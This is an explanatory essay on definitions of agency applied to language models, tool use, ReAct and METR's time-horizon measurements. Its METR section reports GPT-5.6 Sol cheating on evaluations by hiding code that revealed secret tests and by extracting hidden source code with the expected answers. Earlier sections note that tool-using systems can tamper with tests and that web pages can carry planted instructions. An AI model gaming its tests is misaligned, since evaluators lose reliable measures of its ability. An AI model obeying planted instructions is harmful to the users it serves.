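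The thermostat is a harder case. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the thermostat turns on the heating. We can describe the thermostat as keeping the temperature as close as possible to the setting, and how close it gets is a measure that depends on what people do with the windows. We can equally describe it as a switch that closes below 20 degrees. The test needs some way to decide which description is best.

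### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the choice between such descriptions central to his account of belief and desire. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his 2009 explanation of two ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's make-up. The intentional stance treats the thing as if it were a rational agent that chooses its actions based on its beliefs and desires. Dennett also has a design stance, which predicts behaviour from what something was built to do, but Orseau and colleagues leave it aside.

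The intentional stance sometimes fails, as it does with a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, whereas Newton's laws predict that path directly. Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

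*Introduction to Intelligent Agents* (Gini, 2019) quotes a similar example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. A light switch can be described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. Shoham finds this description coherent, but says it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply.

Dennett's stance is closer to Russell and Norvig's stricter test than to their definition. The stance and the stricter test both depend on whether attributing a goal to a system gives the best account of what it does. The three-line vacuum program, by contrast, meets the definition without anyone attributing a belief to the robot. Philosophers who set conditions for agency disagree about whether such attributions describe real mental states.

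### Repairs to the definition

Each row of the table below adds one requirement to Russell and Norvig's definition and applies it to four cases: a calculator, a thermostat, a language model that translates one letter, and a chatbot that helps a user with a dripping tap over many messages. Many verdicts are inferences, because most researchers who proposed these requirements did not discuss all four cases.

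| Added requirement | Calculator | Thermostat | One translation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its outputs affect its later inputs | Sometimes, through the user | Yes | No | Yes, through the user |
| It takes the initiative | No | Arguably | No | Arguably |
| A goal explains its behaviour more simply than a mechanism | Borderline | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| It would act differently if its actions had different effects | No | No | Only if told | Yes, if told |
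| It keeps lasting state and pursues goals over several steps | No | No | No | Disputed |

### Feedback and an agenda

Franklin and Graesser collected ten definitions of "agent" from the research of their day. They suspected that each had grown out of the examples its proposer had in mind, and admitted that their own definition had too. By their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later (the feedback condition).

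Franklin and Graesser's main example of a program that isn't an agent is one that runs a company's payroll. It could be said to sense and act, since it reads the hours worked and prints the pay slips, but what it prints doesn't normally affect what it reads next time. It also fails the "over time" requirement, because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects mistakes as a person types might pass. A thermostat passes because the heater it turns on changes the temperature it reads, and Franklin and Graesser accept this result.

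A single translation fails the test because the user pastes in a letter, copies the English version and closes the window, so nothing that happens afterwards reaches the model. Here Kulveit and colleagues are right that the loop from action back to perception stays open. Each token of the translation does become input for the next, but if that kind of feedback were enough, the square-root calculator would also pass, since Newton's method feeds each guess into the next step.

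The conversation about the tap meets the feedback condition, because the chatbot's advice affects what the user reports next. A calculator in ordinary use also meets it. Someone splitting a restaurant bill adds up the dishes, sees 84 on the display, and types "÷ 4" in response. If feedback through a person counts for the chatbot, it seems that it should also count for the calculator.

The "agenda" requirement doesn't exclude the calculator either. Franklin and Graesser allow the goals to come from a designer, which is how a thermostat can have an agenda, and a calculator's designer had a goal too. The calculator is therefore excluded mostly by the requirement to act continually over a period. A language model also halts after each reply until the chat software calls it again, so a conversation meets that requirement only if a series of separate calls counts as one continuing activity.

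Before stating their definition, Franklin and Graesser also say that an agent does not need anyone else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output, but they left this requirement out of the definition. Including it would have excluded a text-only chatbot, along with Russell and Norvig's English tutor and medical diagnosis system.

The feedback condition excludes some of the textbook's own agents, because an agent in an episodic task does not need feedback. Russell and Norvig list a system that classifies satellite images among their agents, and its label for one image has no effect on the next image. The same is true of their robot that spots defective parts.

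The condition also makes whether something is an agent depend on its situation. Franklin and Graesser say that a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. Similarly, a language model would be an agent in a conversation but not when someone uses it for a single translation. Franklin and Graesser also concede that their definition still covers too many things to be very useful without further requirements.

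### Weak and strong notions

In their 1995 paper "Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice", Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguish a weak notion of an agent from a strong one. Gini summarizes the weak notion as four properties:

- autonomy, which means operating without direct human intervention and having control over one's own actions and internal state;
- social ability, which means interacting with other agents, and possibly with people, through some language;
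- reactivity, which means perceiving the environment and responding to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness, which means taking the initiative and not only responding.

The strong notion adds mental properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

A calculator reacts to keystrokes but has few of the other properties on the list. A thermostat is reactive, and it is autonomous in the sense that it runs all winter without help. It switches on the heating without being asked, but it can't set itself a new goal or use language. Gini asks her students whether a thermostat, a payroll program and a spell checker are agents, and her slides leave the question open.

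Language models have almost the opposite profile. In 1995, conversation was probably the hardest of the four properties to build, and chatbots now have it to a degree that few people then expected. But unlike the thermostat, a chatbot does nothing until it receives a message. Within a reply it can show some initiative, for example by asking what kind of tap the user has or suggesting a check of the valve seat that the user hadn't thought of, though it shows none when it only translates a text.

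The weak notion therefore gives a clear answer only if we decide how much initiative is enough. Franklin and Graesser noticed the same weakness in other definitions of the time. They asked whether a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month would have the "degree of independence" that IBM's definition required. The strong notion avoids this difficulty but raises a harder one. To apply it, we have to know already whether the system has beliefs and intentions, so it can't help settle that question.

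### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between Dennett's stances into a calculation. They call a system a device when one describes it directly by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent when one describes it by a goal it tries to achieve. An observer who has seen some behaviour works out how probable it would have been under each kind of description. With equal prior probabilities for the two kinds, Bayes' rule then gives

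P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Suppose a system makes ten moves, each in one of four directions. An agent with the goal "reach the red balloon" would make each observed move with probability 0.9, and a device that moves at random would make each with probability 0.25. The probability of all ten moves is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for the agent and 0.25¹⁰, or about 0.00000095, for the random device. The odds are therefore 3.6¹⁰, or about 370,000 to 1, in favour of the agent.

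Now suppose the observer also considers a device with those ten moves stored in a list. The device predicts every move with a probability of 1, so it fits the moves better than the goal does, by about 2.9 to 1. The observer can write such a list for any behaviour after seeing it, so if lists carry no penalty, nothing will ever look like an agent.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a standard remedy, which is to give longer descriptions a lower prior probability. A device that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). Each move in the list takes two bits, because there are four directions, so ten moves take 20 bits and the list's weight is 2⁻²⁰. This equals 0.25¹⁰, so the list now does no better than the random device. The goal needs a weight too. If there are four balloons, each goal gets a weight of one quarter, and the odds in favour of the agent fall to about 91,000 to 1.

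With this remedy, the calculation gives odds of 91,000 to 1 that the system is an agent even if it is really a machine that replays ten stored moves, like a music box. The observer can judge only by behaviour, and the machine's behaviour is identical to an agent's.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices chose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. A goal better described some of the triangle's paths, and a rule such as following the wall better described others. They also allowed for a triangle that changes its goal, if it does so rarely.

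Language models do well by this standard. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses a move from the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. Similarly, "it puts the letter into English" is far shorter than a list of billions of weights, even though many translations would satisfy that description. A model that produces a single translation therefore meets the standard even if it receives no feedback. The square-root calculator is a borderline case, like the thermostat, because its goal ("display the number whose square is x") and its mechanism (Newton's method) can both be described briefly.

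The drawback of this definition is that whether something counts as an agent depends on which devices and goals the observer considers, and on the language used to measure the length of a description. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency". If researchers found a short mechanical account of how a language model translates, the model would count as less of an agent even though it hadn't changed.

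### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow, so an observer might mistake it for an agent with that goal. They add that if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, there is hardly any behaviour to compress, so the observer learns nothing by comparing the lengths of descriptions.

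They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

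0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter can now change the world. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this should switch to left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, because heading left is then the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that switches in such trials is choosing its direction because of where that direction leads. A music box would go on playing the same moves.

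A thermostat fails when tested on its own. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, and would keep it on as the room got colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that heaters cool rooms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

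This conclusion matters for language models because their weights also normally stay fixed after training. If adaptation in training counts, a language model together with its training process meets the requirement, because different data or raters would have produced different behaviour. But then a calculator together with its manufacturer meets it too, and the requirement excludes very few things that people make. If adaptation in training doesn't count, the requirement excludes every fixed policy that can't respond to new information about its own effects, including some that play games extremely well.

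Russell and Norvig faced a version of this choice in 1995. They imagined a clockmaker who knew in advance that the clock's owner would fly to Australia and built in a mechanism to reset the hands at the right moment. The clock would behave perfectly, they wrote, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the designer. Animals can be in the same position. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, leaves it outside while she checks the burrow, and then drags it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. Evolution shaped this routine and the wasp can't adapt it, but few people would want a definition of an agent that excludes her.

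Unlike a thermostat, a chatbot can adapt when someone tells it that an action now has different consequences. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person this, for example in ordinary language. It is just as easy to tell a language model. If the user with the dripping tap explains that the shut-off valve in this old house works backwards, so that turning it clockwise opens it, a capable chatbot will change its instructions, although its weights stay the same. If the user with the letter mentions that the reader is a child, the model will probably use simpler words. But someone has to supply the information, because a model that produces a single translation does not observe the translation's effects.

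Whether the chatbot has adopted a new policy or only applied the old one to new input depends on what counts as a trial. In Russell and Norvig's terms, its agent function always had an entry for conversations in which the user says that the valve works backwards. But a person's agent function would also cover every possible history, including those in which someone explains a change, so by this standard people wouldn't adopt new policies either. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem in their mouse example by running repeated trials and letting the mouse adapt only between them. The chatbot adapts if each message is a trial. If each conversation is a trial and the system has no memory between conversations, it starts the next one with the same mistaken assumption about the valve.

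Even after that choice is settled, an experimenter has to change the effects of a system's actions, give it a chance to detect the change, and observe what it does. This is easy in a simulation but much harder with a system already in use, and a log of the system's past behaviour can't replace the experiment.

### Minimum requirements

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three minimum requirements for an agent instead of a single criterion. She notes that Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". She worries that researchers who use the word in different senses can't easily compare their results, and she expects the confusion to spread to policy.

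By her account, an agent must have a measurable effect on its environment, altering it "meaningfully and persistently". It must also pursue goals through planning and action in several steps, and keep a representation of its environment that it updates and that lasts between interactions. She says simple chatbots don't qualify because they usually have no meaningful effect on their environment, keep no lasting state and react instead of pursuing goals. The calculator and a basic thermostat don't qualify either.

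The claim about effects is open to question because it isn't clear how long an effect has to last to count as persistent. The changes of opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly worn off months later, so a chatbot of that kind could meet the "measurable" condition but do badly on "persistently". But the charities keep the money that the participants donated.

Bent presents her requirements as building on Russell and Norvig, but the definition she attributes to them is the demanding list of expectations in their first chapter, not the one-sentence definition in their second. Her requirements exclude some of the textbook's standard examples. She counts as an agent an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner that stores a map, remembers where it has cleaned and returns to its charger. Russell and Norvig's three-line robot does not meet her requirements because it has no map, memory or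 plan.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets a higher minimum for agency, with five elements that must each be at least partly present. A system must have lasting commitments, perceive its situation, weigh how much the situation matters, choose within constraints, and revise its behaviour based on results. The paper is purely theoretical.

The thermostat fails because it only compares the temperature with a number. For Ferreira, a system that weighs what matters must use something it keeps beyond its current input, such as a memory or a prediction of an action's effects, and must judge importance by degree rather than by a fixed rule. Ferreira still accepts that the dial setting records a task someone gave the thermostat, and so calls it a "delegated system" but not a delegated agent.

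A chatbot without lasting memory gets the same label and fails only on the same element. It refuses harmful requests and sometimes asks what the user meant, but Ferreira says these judgements use only the current input, and counts the conversation history as part of that input. By this reasoning, even a hundred messages about the tap in one conversation would not make the chatbot an agent. An assistant that remembers things across conversations and can use tools barely passes, provided it uses what it remembers to judge what is important, for example when deciding what to point out or put off.

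This depends heavily on the difference between what a system keeps and what it receives. In a chat service, that difference depends partly on whether the chat software, which stores the history, counts as part of the system. Memory across conversations raises the same difficulty, because the software can implement it by saving notes and adding them to the context later. Ferreira anticipates this and rules that text merely retrieved into the input doesn't count by itself, because the test is its role in the system's behaviour. An outsider may not be able to identify that role. Ferreira accepts this and says that nobody can reliably classify a system whose records don't show the required elements.

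## What changes when a language model is given tools and search?

Tools let a language model find things out and change things without a person in between. A chatbot that only exchanges text already meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, but tools add sensors and actuators, which gives people much more reason to analyse the system as an agent. The companies that build systems with tools often reserve the word "agent" for them, and their definitions require the model to direct its own steps, which the textbook doesn't.

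### How a tool call works

To use a tool, a language model writes the name of a function and the inputs for it. If a user asks whether it is raining in Leeds, for example, the model might write the name of a weather function and the input "Leeds". The network still only computes probabilities for the next token. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads.

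1. The scaffold puts the question into the context, along with a description of each available tool. One of them is `get_weather`, which takes the name of a city.
2. The model produces tokens as usual, but this time they spell out `get_weather("Leeds")` instead of an answer.
3. The scaffold recognizes a complete call, pauses the model and sends the request to a weather service.
4. The service returns "light rain", and the scaffold adds those words to the context.
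5. The model continues from the longer context and produces a sentence for the user.

If the model writes another call at step 5, the scaffold runs that one too. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

A model can learn the format of a tool call from descriptions and examples in its context, or developers can train it on examples of tool use. The scaffold can describe every tool in the context if there are only five or ten, but Wang and colleagues explain that when there are hundreds, a separate program usually shortlists the relevant ones first.

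A tool call is only text until other software runs it. If a model writes a command that deletes a folder, a text-only interface shows the user the command, while a scaffold that runs commands deletes the folder. The network's computation can be identical in both cases.

### Which tools are sensors and which are actuators?

In Russell and Norvig's terms, Wang and colleagues' perception tools are sensors and their action tools are actuators. Computation tools are arguably neither. A calculator's answer depends only on the numbers the model sent, so it gives no new information about the environment, and the calculation doesn't change the environment. The calculator works more like a part of the agent program that runs elsewhere.

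| Tool | What it does for the system | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, file reader | Brings in facts about the environment | Sensor |
| Email, file editor | Changes something outside | Actuator |
| Calculator | Works out a result from the model's own input | Arguably neither |
| Search engine | Sends out a query and brings back documents | Both |
| Code runner | Whatever the code does | Any of these |

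One tool can have several roles. In SQL, a language for working with databases, one command can compute a square root, another can read a list of names and a third can add a new name. Code runners are especially hard to classify. Wang and colleagues list a Python interpreter under computation, while Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counts running code as an action. Both choices are reasonable, because a code runner can add up numbers without changing anything, but it can also delete a file.

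Stein's study sorted 177,436 publicly available tools into perception, reasoning and action tools. All use the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, such as those that let a model operate a web browser or a whole computer.

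A language model did the sorting, and human experts who checked samples agreed with it 81% of the time. Stein measured use by downloads, and could match download counts to only about a fifth of the programs that supply the tools. A download shows that someone installed a tool, but is little evidence of how often a model called it afterwards.

### Search as information gathering

A search tool is both a sensor and an actuator because the model uses it to send a query, and the results become the model's next percept. Russell and Norvig call acting in order to perceive "information gathering", as when a pedestrian looks before crossing the road.

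Whether a search is rational depends on how much it is likely to help and how much time and money it takes. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores 0, and each search deducts 0.05 points for the time and money used (these figures are invented). The model would answer a question about the weather in Leeds correctly with probability 0.6 from its training alone and 0.95 after a search. Its expected score would be 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 with a search and 0.60 without one. It would name the capital of France correctly with probability 0.999 without searching, and the deduction means it could score at most 0.95 if it searched. A rational agent would therefore search for the weather and name the capital without searching.

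The same reasoning applies to tools that only read. A model has to request a file before it can see the contents, so even a pure sensor needs an action to operate it. A model with tools can choose much of what it perceives next, while a text-only model has to wait for whatever the user types.

Searching the web creates risks both in what the model sends and in what it reads. A query that contains a patient's name gives that name to the search company. A web page can contain instructions that an attacker planted for the model to follow. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to encounter such instructions if it reads the open web, and that it can carry them out only if it also has tools for acting.

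### A coding task, step by step

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a format in which a model cycles through a thought, an action and an observation. The invented example below follows that format. A restaurant has a small Python program whose `share` function divides a total equally. The user complains that split bills come out wrong. In Python, `/` is ordinary division, while `//` divides and drops the fraction.

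| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what fails | Run the tests | One of three fails: 90 split four ways gives 22, and should give 22.5 |
| 2 | The fraction is missing, so look at the function | Read `bill.py` | `share` returns `total // people` |
| 3 | Ordinary division will keep the fraction | Change `//` to `/` | File saved |
| 4 | Check the change | Run the tests | The bill test passes, but the seating test now fails because it needs a whole number |
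| 5 | Something else must use `share` | Search the project for `share` | `seating.py` uses it to count chairs per table |
| 6 | Chairs need whole numbers | Make `seating.py` use `//` itself | File saved |
| 7 | Check again | Run the tests | All three pass |

The model then tells the user what it changed. A text-only chatbot would probably have suggested the edit in step 3 too if the user had pasted in `share`, but it could not have discovered the broken seating plan unless the user ran the tests and reported back. With tools, the edit in step 3 changes what the system perceives in step 4, without a person having to relay the result.

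Yao and colleagues also describe this loop in symbols. At step t, the context is

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action. This is close to Russell and Norvig's agent function, except that the history includes the agent's own actions and the result is a set of probabilities.

They then enlarge the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an "action" in L. It only lengthens the context, without affecting the environment or bringing back an observation. Thoughts fit more naturally into the textbook's scheme as part of the agent program's internal work, since an action has to affect something outside the agent. If thoughts are excluded, the trace contains seven actions before the final reply.

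The PEAS description shows how much the tools change:

| | Text-only model that helps with code | Model with coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | The user's program works after the user follows the advice | The program works, nothing else breaks, and the cost stays low |
| Environment | The user and, through the user, the program | The project's files, the computer that runs them, the web and the user |
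| Actuators | Text on a screen | File edits, commands, search queries and text on a screen |
| Sensors | What the user types or pastes | File contents, test results, search results and what the user types |

The tests are only a rough measure of whether the program works. If the designer scores the system by how many tests pass, the system can score well by tampering with the tests, much as the vacuum cleaner could collect more dirt by dumping out what it had collected and picking it up again.

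### The kind of environment and the kind of agent

The textbook's labels for this environment are mostly the same as for a conversation. The environment is partially observable, since at step 3 the system had read one file and had no information that another depended on it. It is sequential, because the edit at step 3 caused the failure at step 4. It is dynamic if a colleague can change the same files while the system is working, but practically static if the system works on a private copy.

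Tools change how the system can respond to these difficulties. It can look at more files, undo an edit or run the tests again. It can also make things worse, since one mistake may spoil everything that follows. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* that a badly formatted action, a failed call or a missing observation could ruin an entire run in early systems.

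Zhang and colleagues describe newer systems with a persistent workspace, where files, logs and saved procedures survive from one task to the next. Such a system can keep a memory in its environment. If a user mentions a nut allergy, the system can write this in a file and read it months later, when the message is no longer in the context. It still has to read the file before recommending a cake if it is to take the allergy into account.

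Among the textbook's agent types, the coding system most resembles a model-based, goal-based agent. Its context holds information about files it can't currently see, and in its written thoughts it names a goal and chooses steps towards it. But the resemblance is in behaviour, since a written plan doesn't prove that the network chose its actions by predicting their results.

The system is a learning agent only in a loose sense. Its weights normally stay fixed while it works, but a procedure it saves in its workspace can improve its later behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), explains that the scaffold, which it calls a "harness", may also use reinforcement learning to adjust the agent's behaviour based on the results of its actions.

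### ReAct with and without actions

Yao and colleagues tested whether actions and thoughts help. They used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, without changing the weights. Two of their tasks depended on knowledge. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and FEVER has claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. The researchers wrote six solved examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and put them in the context.

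The model could use three commands. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, another found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and the third submitted an answer. The researchers made the search tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look up. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
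| Thoughts, no actions | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Thoughts, no actions, majority vote of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions, no thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and voting | 35.1 | 64.6 |
| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

Adding actions to thoughts raised the score on FEVER by 4.6 points and lowered it on HotpotQA by 2 points. To find out why, the researchers read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without actions and none of those with actions. But errors in reasoning, such as repeating the same step, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of the failures without actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from Wikipedia searches that returned nothing useful.

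The best result on FEVER came from a rule about when to gather information. The model first answered several times without searching. If no answer came up at least half the time, the system switched to ReAct and looked things up.

The other two tasks can't be done without acting, so the researchers compared actions alone with actions plus thoughts. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, the player has to find and move objects. With the best of six sets of examples, the model succeeded in 71% of 134 new games with thoughts and 45% without. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, the model bought an item that met every requirement in 40.0% of trials with thoughts and 30.1% without. Human experts succeeded in 59.6%.

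*ReAct* attributes these gains to the combination of reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. Its experiments on ALFWorld found that performance depended on how closely the solved examples in the context resembled the new task, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Small changes to those examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt the results. If this is right, the model in 2022 was partly copying a pattern, and its written thoughts are weak evidence that it was planning.

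Both papers mainly used a few examples in the context to show models the format. Yao and colleagues also trained smaller models on 3,000 successful runs, and their results suggested that training would work better than examples alone. After this training, an 8-billion-weight model using ReAct beat a 62-billion-weight model that relied only on examples, whichever method the larger model used. Training on records of actions and observations has since become a standard way to build tool-using systems, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

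### How long a task can such a system complete?

Tool-using systems have improved quickly on software tasks. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) recounts early results on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source projects. At first, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. A later system called SWE-agent, which gave a model a purpose-built interface to a computer, solved 12.5%.

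The best-known measure of progress since then comes from METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures difficulty, and that an AI system usually finishes a task several times faster than the expert.

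To make an estimate, METR connects the model to a scaffold with tools and runs it six times on each task. It then fits a curve that links the expert's time to the probability of success. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the length of a task, such a curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t = h, the probability is one half. With invented values of h = 120 minutes and k = 1, the model would succeed on a four-hour task with probability 1/3, and its 80% time horizon would be only 30 minutes.

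The curve averages over large differences between tasks. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives some rounded values:

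| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

These values describe a model together with a scaffold. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the values for only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that runs their tool calls (METR, 2026).

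The estimates became much less certain as models reached the hardest tasks. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that the tasks it used could not reliably measure anything above that. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

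METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treats these runs, and METR does not consider any of the values reliable. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication.

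The cheating clearly illustrates the textbook's warning about performance measures. Better tools make cheating easier, because a system that can read files and run code can also inspect the program that scores it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relies on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

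Critics doubt that we can learn much about ordinary work from even the reliable measurements. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human comparison group was small and biased, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: software scores every task automatically, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few tasks have penalties for a mistake or limits on resources. In Russell and Norvig's terms, METR tested single agents in unusually forgiving environments with well-defined performance measures.

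Witkin concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That may be fair, but models still improved on the tasks themselves. GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take an expert about 30 seconds, and later models could do tasks that take hours. METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in two hours, and it found that systems did worse on messier tasks.

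### What builders mean by an "agent"

Builders usually define an agent by what decides its next step. Anthropic's 2024 guide "Building effective agents" describes agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Bent quotes this definition alongside one from LangChain, a company that makes software for building such systems. LangChain calls a system an agent if a language model decides its control flow, meaning the order in which its steps run. The programmer Simon Willison says more briefly that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

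Suppose a company's help desk uses a program that searches the manual for each customer's question, puts the top three passages into a language model's context and has the model write a reply. The program perceives questions and acts by sending replies, so it is an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition. It isn't an agent by Anthropic's or LangChain's definition, because ordinary code fixes the order of the steps. If the company lets the model decide whether to search again, and with which words, the program starts to meet those definitions too. The textbook's three-line vacuum robot can't meet them, because a programmer chose its rules and it contains no language model.

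Stein's analysis separates an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the set of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools. Its autonomy is how far it can work without outside direction, which depends on its configuration. A coding system can ask for permission before every command or run them all unattended, with the same sensors and actuators. Russell and Norvig define an agent only by perceiving and acting, so their definition covers both settings. Builders' definitions depend more on autonomy and are closer to the list of expectations for agents in the textbook's first chapter.

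These definitions have no sharp boundary because autonomy comes in degrees. Bent reports that OpenAI treats being agent-like as a matter of degree, measured by how well a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". She also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who sees a grey zone between prompting a model once, which clearly doesn't make it an agent, and clear cases of agents that plan, use tools and work through many steps. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% limited their agents' autonomy, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, a limit the coding example above would just meet.

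Defining agents by what makes the decisions can make them hard to identify from their behaviour. Canale and Soulis faced this problem when they wanted to find unapproved AI agents on company computers. They defined an agent as software that contacts a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has tools that affect its environment. A script of a few dozen lines can qualify. They argue that every such agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to some other online service. An ordinary software installer, for example, also contacts a remote service and runs commands.

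They tested this on a small set of artificial agents and harmless programs, all on one workstation. Two detection rules that looked only at connections and running programs wrongly flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector flagged none of them, because it also identified which remote service each program contacted. By Russell and Norvig's definition, the twins were also agents.

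## What changes when a language model controls a robot?

A robot with cameras and motors meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent with or without a language model, as does the vacuum cleaner with a three-line program. Adding a language model changes how the robot chooses its actions. In some designs the model only ranks actions that other software carries out, while in others it produces the motor commands itself.

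### Choosing among ready-made skills

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which a language model helps a one-armed kitchen robot on wheels decide what to do next. The robot has a set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. Each skill has a short text description, a program that performs it, and an estimate of how likely it is to succeed in the robot's current situation.

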